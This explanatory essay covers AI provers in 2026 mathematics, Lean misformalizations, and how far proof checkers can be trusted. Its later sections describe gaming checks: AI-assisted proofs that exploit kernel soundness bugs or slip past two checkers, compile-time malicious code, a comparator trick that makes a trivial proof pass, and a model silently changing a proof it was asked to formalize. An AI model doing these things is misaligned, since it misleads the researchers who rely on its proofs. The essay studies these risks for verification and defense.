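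OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and posted 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Quanta Magazine put the number of results at 377 in November, and the difference may reflect later changes to the collection. The 372 include substantial progress as well as full solutions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

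People did little steering in October. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, and Slashdot reports that almost all did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. By comparison, The Next Web reports that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. TechSpot reports that the computing for that project cost millions of dollars.

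The best-known result in the October release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others almost none can. The conjecture says that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

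The proof matters because theorists had spent two decades proving theorems that assume the conjecture. One such theorem is about splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard algorithm always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and if the conjecture holds, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. The proof made that theorem and many others unconditional. In his October post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. A single prompt can therefore, at least occasionally, produce more than rearrangements of known ideas.

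Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it counts only the errors that someone found within a day. OpenAI had formalized many of the proofs in Lean but not all of them, and Lean would have rejected an argument with a sign error in it. The episode also shows how quickly a bad lemma spreads, since one mistake took down three papers. (Whether the Lean code for a given paper proves what the paper says is a separate question.)

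The mathematician Benjamin Friedman complains in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that each of these papers lists its author only as "OpenAI". Readers therefore cannot tell who selected the 4,000 problems or prepared their statements for the model.

### Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points that together determine how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these zeros lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Before the hypothesis was proved, mathematicians measured their progress partly by the proportion of zeros they could prove to be on the line, which they had raised to 41.6 percent over the decades.

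*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Two developed the key ideas, thirteen contributed to them, thirty looked for new ideas and failed, thirteen checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros are on the critical line.

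Claude combined work from a recent series of papers by four number theorists and a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It set up a space of functions with a quadratic form, a rule that assigns a number to each function. Zeros on the line contribute directions in which this number is positive, and zeros off the line contribute directions in which it is negative, so Claude had to show that there are many positive directions.

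One can do this without finding the directions individually. By the simplest inequality of this kind, if a list of numbers has a positive sum T and their squares add up to S, then at least T²/S of the numbers are positive. If the sum is 12 and the squares add up to 18, for example, at least eight of them are positive. Claude's argument used an inequality based on the same two kinds of totals, and treated all the zeros together without first separating the good ones from the bad ones.

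The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, checked the paper, and Claude worked with a colleague of theirs on a Lean version that passed the comparator. This was not quite a delegated lemma, because the AI proved a different statement from the one the human had set. Number theorists happened to care about the statement it proved and already had a record to beat. In a field without such records, a by-product of this kind would be much harder to recognize as progress.

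Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis, but on 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the more general version, which covers a family of similar functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's account that he worked with Claude repeatedly over months, guiding it as an expert in the field. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code. A day later, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the statement already in Mathlib.

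Outsiders can't tell how much of this was Alpöge's doing. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers of *First Proof*, had asked in February, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The answer matters a lot for measuring what AI systems can do alone, but less to a researcher who needs a lemma and is limited mainly by expert time. A single prompt takes minutes of an expert's time, while the Riemann proof took months from one of the few people qualified to guide the work. A method that needs such a person for each hard lemma will not produce many hard lemmas.

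### How often did it fail?

In the spring Terence Tao described the AI results on open problems as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Tao and three colleagues had already shown how to report everything. They tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better mathematical constructions by rewriting computer programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Since then, the number of attempts has become available for several other sets of problems:

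| Problems | Who chose them | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First Proof*, February | Mathematicians, from unpublished work | 10 | 2 in the organizers' trials; at least 5 by OpenAI's count |
| Erdős problems, Google DeepMind | Volunteers who had stated them in Lean | 353 | 9 |
| *First Proof*, June | Mathematicians, from unpublished work | 10 | 7 by at least one of four systems |
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI | Not published | 10 |
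| OpenAI, October | OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372, including partial progress |
| Random recent conjectures | Random draw from new papers | 200 | 125 proposed solutions; about 105 passed an AI review |

The last row comes from *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* by Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), who wanted a sample of conjectures that had not been chosen for difficulty or fame. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, used language models to remove those that were not really open, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol with a simple instruction to prove or refute it. Unresolved conjectures went to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then, if still unresolved, to GPT-6 Astra Pro, each time with the earlier attempts attached.

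The first prompt produced a proposed solution for 82 of the 200 conjectures. The second pass added 26 and the third 17. A pass typically cost between $0.41 and $1.71 per conjecture, so the experiment probably cost around $400, or about $4 for each solution that passed review. DeepMind's Erdős solutions cost nearly $12,000 each, including failures. Most of that gap is probably because the Erdős problems are harder, but DeepMind also required complete Lean proofs, while Jenne and colleagues accepted prose proofs.

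The 105 may be too high, because no expert checked the solutions. The reviewer was a new copy of the model that wrote the solution, so it may miss the same errors, and it accepted every proof and counterexample from the third pass.

Some of the refutations also don't settle the question the conjecture was meant to ask. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and about 60 percent of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review were standard objects that any specialist would try early on. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one vertex, which the model labeled a "literal counterexample". Whoever stated those conjectures had probably forgotten to exclude such cases. Finding such an omission in one's own lemma is still useful before building on it.

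Still, 200 random conjectures are a better guide to what to expect from delegation than ten famous theorems. A lemma in a new theory is more like a conjecture from last month's paper than like the Riemann hypothesis. Few people have tried to prove it, its wording may contain a mistake, and an AI may settle it for a dollar or two. *First Proof* offers similar evidence. Its organizers controlled the conditions, experts did the grading, and seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system.

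The companies' announcements leave out most of what someone delegating lemmas would want to know. OpenAI reports an average of three hours of computing for the October results, but that average covers only the problems the model solved. If the model also spent three hours on each problem it failed to solve, it used about 32 hours per result.

In October, after consulting an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, OpenAI published the number of problems it had attempted, which it had not done in August. It declined the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. Publishing the number was an improvement, but a researcher would learn more from knowing which fields the roughly 3,600 problems without a result came from, whether the model made partial progress on them, and how often it produced a convincing but incorrect proof.

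OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish whatever the model solved, so a 9 percent success rate gave it hundreds of results. A researcher, however, usually needs a particular lemma, and often several at once. If an argument depends on five lemmas and an AI has an independent 50 percent chance of proving each, it will prove all five about 3 percent of the time. Otherwise, the researcher has to find a way around the missing lemmas, which means choosing new statements.

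## Does the formal statement say what its author meant?

A human who delegates a lemma still has to write its statement, and people often get statements wrong. The careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Kevin Buzzard warns about on Xena takes only two lines. Slightly reworded, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The word `Prop` marks this as a claim, and the second line means "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". The code compiles, but the claim is false. ℕ includes 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample.

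A formalization error that makes a statement false is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof, and an AI that also looks for disproofs can often find a counterexample quickly. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. The AI returns a valid proof, the kernel accepts it, and the human gets no warning that it proves a different claim.

### How statements go wrong

Edge cases cause many misformalizations, partly because Lean gives an answer where mathematicians would say there is none. In Lean, 2 / 0 = 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such cases in five sets of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 problems, many of them near-duplicates, and proved that 398 of the warnings pointed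 to real defects.

The same problem could ruin the theorem from the opening section about a supervisor who samples an AI's answers. Suppose a theorist defines the share of bad answers as the number of bad answers divided by the total, with both as natural numbers. Lean rounds the result down, so the share is 0 even when 99 answers in 100 are bad. Because the theorem assumes that the share is at least ε, an AI would still prove it, but the proof would cover only systems whose answers are all bad.

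In the extreme case, nothing satisfies the assumptions, and the theorem is true but empty, like the claim that every even prime above 10 is a perfect square. CombiBench, one of the five problem sets, once had a problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its formal version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. No N above 0 meets this assumption, because shifting a sequence by zero places changes nothing, which makes 0 a period of every sequence. A short proof could therefore settle the formal problem without addressing the intended question.

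A formal statement can also be weaker than the original because it omits part of the problem. One of the audited problems asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The formal version leaves out the equality cases, so a prover could pass without finding them.

Errors with quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists", are harder to see. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, also called Formal Conjectures. The Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus attempted came from this collection. In Problem 944, the question is whether, for all numbers k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph (a network of points and links) with a certain property. An early formal version fixed the set of points in advance, so it required such a graph on every set of points, even a single point, when the original problem required only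 that some set would work.

Sometimes the theorem statement is correct but relies on a faulty definition. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial fits the definition, and every theorem that assumes such a polynomial is vacuously true.

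A correct definition can also make a formal statement wrong if it doesn't fit the problem. Problem 274 asks whether one can split a group, a set with an operation like addition, into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes. The formalizer used Mathlib's definition of a partition, but for subgroups that definition requires only that the pieces generate the whole group, not that they cover it. For example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate all the whole numbers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1.

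The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalizations and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formal version changed or left out part of the written claim | 140 | Problem 944, with its points fixed in advance |
| The formalizer misunderstood how Lean represents something | 103 | Odd coefficients; problem 274 |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | A question by Ben Green that he meant only for large enough numbers |
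| The wording changed as people repeated it | 15 | Problem 918, where an upper bound became an exact value |
| A detail of Lean's syntax changed the meaning | 9 | Problem 1054, with a bracket in the wrong place |
| The original claim contained a mathematical error | 1 | Problem 728 |

In 252 of these cases, or 87 percent, the written claim was accurate and explicit, and the error occurred in translation. That is encouraging for delegation because more careful translation can prevent such errors, though even careful people miss some. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution to the collection, yet an audit of 100 of its statements found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of the 14 were at least as hard as the intended problems, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Those three matter most to someone delegating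 a lemma, because an AI could have proved them without anyone noticing the error.

The written claim may also be wrong before anyone translates it. A problem in ProverBench, another of the audited sets, gives the solutions of an equation with two of its variables swapped, so even a perfect translation of it is false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests how well AI systems translate statements into Lean, uses 227 claims from university textbooks. Eighteen of them are false as written or lost necessary context when the team extracted them.

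### AI proofs of unintended claims

For given positive constants ε and C, Erdős problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. (Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) If ε is less than 1, a = b = n is an easy solution for large n, because both products are then n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n. The source had left out an upper limit that would keep a + b − n below a constant multiple of log n.

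On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős Problem #728, produced by Harmonic's system Aristotle, when the problem's intended meaning was still unclear. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle then produced a proof of the intended version, which Aristotle finished in Lean on 6 January.

Problem 124 had gone less well a few weeks earlier. Aristotle proved the formal statement on its own, and people began celebrating online. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement first. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version was in the original 1996 paper. The easier one was in two obscure 1997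 collections, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that the problem without it follows from a known result.

An ambiguous word led AlphaProof Nexus to prove unintended versions of two problems. The density of a set of whole numbers is the proportion of numbers up to N that belong to the set, in the limit as N grows. For some sets the proportion keeps rising and falling without approaching a limit, so mathematicians also use the lower and upper density, roughly the lowest and highest values to which it keeps returning. Problems 125 and 741(i) used only the word "density". Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent found proofs for the ordinary density, after which the wording on Bloom's website was changed to "lower density"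 in one problem and "upper density" in the other. The agent then proved those versions as well.

The agent also solved a problem from Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. A numerical search found a possible counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that it was valid. In these cases, proving the unintended version was still useful because it exposed the ambiguity while the people who cared about the problem were available to resolve it.

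*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows how common the problem can be. In the run mentioned in the previous section, Gemini attempted 700 Erdős problems, and mathematicians graded 200 of its answers. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Most of the other 50 failed because Gemini had not been given the conventions on Bloom's website, such as which of two operations the word "convolution" refers to. Gemini was writing ordinary prose, so Lean did not cause these failures.

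Gemini correctly solved problem 75 as written, a nontrivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed. The team found it easier to check the proofs than to work out whether they answered the right question and whether somebody had already published the answer.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

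Sometimes the Lean code that comes with a paper is for a different theorem. Buzzard reports that of the 290 theorems for which OpenAI released Lean code in October, around 38 (about 13 percent) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished when it published them. theHigherGeometer believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a question in topology, has the same problem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the release's written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

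Someone who knows Lean can spot most of these gaps by reading the main statement, if it is short enough to read. In November, nobody could have confirmed the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, by reading its last line, because it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Mathlib did not yet have some of the necessary definitions, such as the cycle class map, which links two ways of describing a shape.

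The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

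Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If an error had turned one of the 26 groups into some other group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof would not expose an error that made an entry too broad, because admitting extra groups makes the theorem easier to prove. The argument also depends on mathematicians already believing that the classification is true, and nobody has that kind of background knowledge about a new lemma.

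### When the Lean proof departs from the written one

An AI often formalizes a written proof whose main theorem somebody has already stated correctly in Lean. The resulting Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-6 Astra received a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorization without saying so and returned a valid proof, which the kernel accepted.

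They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of a simpler equation, along with the solution's first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is slightly weaker. Both proofs break the input into waves of different frequencies and lose one derivative in solving the equation for each wave. The waves' contributions must then have a finite sum. To ensure this, the paper uses terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which takes three more derivatives, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which takes four.

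Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure with one quantity, but the Lean code uses two because it follows a different argument. Neither bound clearly implies the other.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has not checked the paper's version of these steps. They do not dispute that the Lean code proves the final theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The difference matters little to someone who needs only the final theorem, but a researcher who wants to reuse an intermediate lemma should take it from the code, because the paper's version may be stronger than anything Lean has checked.

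A formal proof can also differ from the informal one by correcting it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) started from a proof that ChatGPT had drafted and Aristotle had formalized. The human authors noticed only after the formalization was finished that a function in ChatGPT's draft sometimes sent different inputs to the same output, which left a gap in the proof. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked, and they used that function in the paper.

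### Catching a wrong statement

The safest formal statement is one that was written before the proof and uses only definitions that experts have vetted. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis met both conditions. Torres points out that it was the only thing people could compare with the original claim, because Alpöge released no written proof. OpenAI took its formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem from Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

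Vetted definitions are most common in fields where many people have already used Lean. Formal Conjectures has 4,689 statements about number theory and 122 about information, communication and circuits. Its maintainers also keep 251 files of definitions and lemmas that are not yet in Mathlib. Researchers in a new field have to write more of the definitions themselves. Even a well-vetted definition can be the wrong one to use, as problem 274 shows.

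A new definition needs sanity lemmas, which are easy facts that must hold if the definition is right. Trying to prove that x + 3 has odd coefficients would have exposed the error in the polynomial definition. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are checks or groundwork of this kind. Test cases work similarly. AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition of a number sequence gave the correct first few terms before it could attempt a conjecture about the sequence. But a wrong definition can still pass such a test, for example if its first error is in the eleventh term and the test covers only the first ten.

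The best way to check that a theorem isn't empty is to find one example that meets all its assumptions. For the supervisor theorem, a researcher could ask the AI to prove that the assumptions hold for 100 answers, one of them bad, with ε = 1/100. The proof would fail because Lean rounds the share of bad answers down to 0, and the researcher would find the mistake.

AI provers can also test a formal statement before anyone relies on it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark with 200 formal statements of research problems, reports automated attempts to prove the statements with correct and incorrect answers filled in. An easy proof of an incorrect answer would have exposed a bad statement, but the attempts neither proved nor refuted any of the statements. The paper also reports Lean proofs for 50 of the solved problems.

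A prover's failure is good evidence that a formal statement is wrong only if the prover is strong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two small AI provers 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove, and neither solved any. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Nobody could have distinguished the impossible problems from the hard ones by the failures alone.

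A language model can compare the formal statement with the written one. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, it caught 91 percent of the known errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were right. Newer models are probably better. GPT-6 Astra explained each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in about three minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it where to look, and they took much longer to check its answers by hand.

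When AI does both the translation and the review, the review can miss serious errors. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking. For one book, Meta reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through the formalized statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

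Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution. If the equation always has a solution, there is no such n, and the definition is meaningless. A common way of writing "smallest" in Lean returns 0 in that case, so the code compiles and Lean can prove theorems about n even though the textbook's n does not exist. No program can decide for every equation whether such an n exists. The result has little bearing on any particular lemma, whose author can often prove that the objects in it exist.

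A researcher can also have two people or AI systems formalize a claim separately, then ask an AI to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. A proof that they are not equivalent would show that at least one translator had misread the claim or that the claim was ambiguous. If it was ambiguous, the researcher can keep both versions, as the maintainers of Formal Conjectures encourage contributors to do. But equivalence can be hard to prove, and two translators, especially two copies of the same model, can make the same mistake. Both may also copy an error that was already in the written claim.

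These checks cannot establish what the author meant. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians have to guess what he meant from his papers, whereas Green could clarify his own problem in a message. Researchers who delegate their own lemmas can also clarify what they meant, provided they know exactly what they want to claim. In a new theory, they may still be working that out when they write the statement.

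## Can a proof checker be trusted when the prover is a powerful AI?

Suppose a researcher has stated a lemma correctly and an AI returns a few thousand lines of Lean code as the proof. In a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard says he thinks such code can be strong evidence, but only after somebody has tested it. He writes that some people believe the lemma must be true because Lean has checked the code, while others give the code little weight because Lean's kernel has had bugs and AI systems cheat when it benefits them. Once Buzzard knows that the formal statement is right, he asks whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in the kernel. In mid-November nobody had finished these tests for many of OpenAI's October papers, although Buzzard had no reason to think that any would fail.

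### Compiling code that an AI wrote

A project that compiles without errors may still contain an unchecked proof, because Lean checks only the files that the project's build instructions include. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who believe they have proved a theorem, therefore includes a check that the build covers the file with the main theorem. It also calls for a complete project rather than a single file.

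Before Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, he put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can touch. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so code from an AI could in theory delete the user's files. The proof turned out to be too big for his computer, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about it until he saw it compile.

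Most delegated lemmas will be small enough to compile on a laptop, but the other risks remain. The Lean Language Reference describes four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Double blue check mark beside the theorem in the editor | Gaps and errors in this proof | Gaps and added axioms in results that the proof uses |
| `#print axioms` | Those gaps and axioms | Code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
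| Replaying the compiled files through the kernel | Theorems that skipped the kernel | Code that changes the meaning of the statement or takes over the computer |
| Comparator | Altered statements and attacks during compilation | A wrong statement, or a flaw in the kernel or the sandbox |

The blue check marks are enough for everyday work by honest people. For any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI proofs, the Reference recommends always using a comparator. Older versions of Lean allowed proofs to rely on calculations that ran outside the kernel. These proofs show an extra axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, and a comparator cannot check them.

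### Comparing the AI's theorem with the researcher's

The last line of the AI's code can look exactly like the researcher's lemma but make a different claim, because Lean lets users define their own notation and earlier code can give a familiar symbol a new meaning. A comparator compares the definitions behind the two statements, not how they look. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, built one to judge AI entries in mathematics competitions and launched it in June 2026.

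To use Comparator, the researcher writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` as the proof, and the AI supplies a solution file containing the same theorem with a real proof. According to its documentation (Lean's *Comparator*), the tool compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, a list of definitions, statements and proofs that cannot run code. It then confirms that every definition the statement uses is the same in both exports and that the proof relies only on axioms the researcher allows. Finally, it has the kernel check the exported proof.

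This works only if the challenge file imports only code the researcher trusts. The researcher must also not have already compiled the AI's file on the same machine, because malicious code in it could have rewritten the challenge. This second condition is easy to break, since most people who receive a new proof will open it to see whether it works.

A comparator also gives less protection when the researcher leaves part of the statement open. Someone who does not know whether a lemma is true may want the AI to prove or disprove it, and might write this:

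```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : MyLemma ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The AI is meant to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and then prove that answer correct. But it can fill in `MyLemma` instead. The theorem then states that the lemma is true exactly when the lemma is true, which takes one line to prove, and the comparator accepts it. The documentation shows this trick with the Riemann hypothesis as the lemma, and advises that a person or another program check every answer of this kind. A simpler solution is to set two challenges, one with the lemma and one with its negation, and let the AI solve either.

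### Why the kernel came under suspicion

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug can make every statement provable, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, recalls that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years. He gives two reasons why this changed in 2026. AI models became very good at finding bugs. They also began to write much longer proofs, and some people wondered whether an AI with a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug in the kernel because that was less work.

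On 22 July the Lean developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect a comparator, which runs the kernel on exported data.

A more embarrassing case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that one always reaches 1 by starting with any positive whole number and repeatedly halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. But the disproof was invalid. It exploited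 the kernel's failure to check part of its input.

De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and that the developers had a fix an hour after the report. De Moura calls the problem a programming mistake and sees no fault in Lean's logic.

Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof was built in a way that got past both checkers. Bailey's project had fixed nanoda's bug a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

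This case shows the limits of using several checkers. Two programs written by different people are unlikely to both miss an accidental error in an honest proof. But a prover that is searching for something both programs will accept can find one flaw in each and combine them. Checkers can also share a bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part.

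In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues against storing complete proofs for a second checker to verify. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and says that in the Collatz case both the kernel and the second checker failed. He favors Isabelle's older design, in which only a small protected core of the program can create theorems and nobody needs to store the proofs.

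Paulson wrote this on 30 July, and two days later de Moura reported contrary evidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI that specializes in cybersecurity. The AI found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. Defenders went looking for these bugs, so Paulson's claim about false proofs in real use may still hold. But a stored proof has another advantage when the prover is untrusted, because someone can check it on a different machine after the AI's code has stopped running.

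Breitner still considers the fear of sneaky provers theoretical. He has seen publicity stunts that made an AI agent look sneaky, but he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He is in a good position to know, but he could not have seen an exploit that nobody noticed. People examined the Collatz disproof closely because the result was sensational, and a false lemma that its author already believed would attract much less attention.

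### Checkers that come with a proof

The first response to the bugs was to add more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, Lean's public test site for checkers, now has 36. Breitner thought the real solution was a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years but had not finished it.

On 30 July, Breitner began trying another approach with Claude. He first had it build a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. After a few weeks the checker could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and he abandoned it. A later attempt became con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved correct under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced its inclusion in Lean on 15 October.

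Con-leche's correctness proof translates Lean into set theory. In Lean, a statement is a type, which is roughly a collection, and a proof of the statement is a member of that collection. The translation turns each type into a set and each proof into an element of that set. A false statement such as 2 = 3 becomes the empty set. The correctness theorem implies that whenever con-leche accepts a proof, the proof's element belongs to the statement's set. Because the empty set has no elements, con-leche cannot accept a proof of 2 = 3. The theorem covers the whole checking algorithm, so it rules out every programming mistake in the algorithm that could let a false theorem through, including mistakes nobody has thought of.

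The guarantee did not make checking slower. Con-leche checks Mathlib with about 31 percent fewer machine instructions than the official kernel, and it takes about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler could still make it give wrong results. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, then proved in Lean that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from compiler errors. Users can now run these two kernels and several others on a project with `lake check --paranoid`.

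This guarantee is somewhat circular, because con-leche is meant to back up Lean's official kernel, and that same kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. A flaw in the official kernel would undermine the guarantee only if the proof used the flaw, either by accident or because Claude did so on purpose. Other kernels can recheck the proof.

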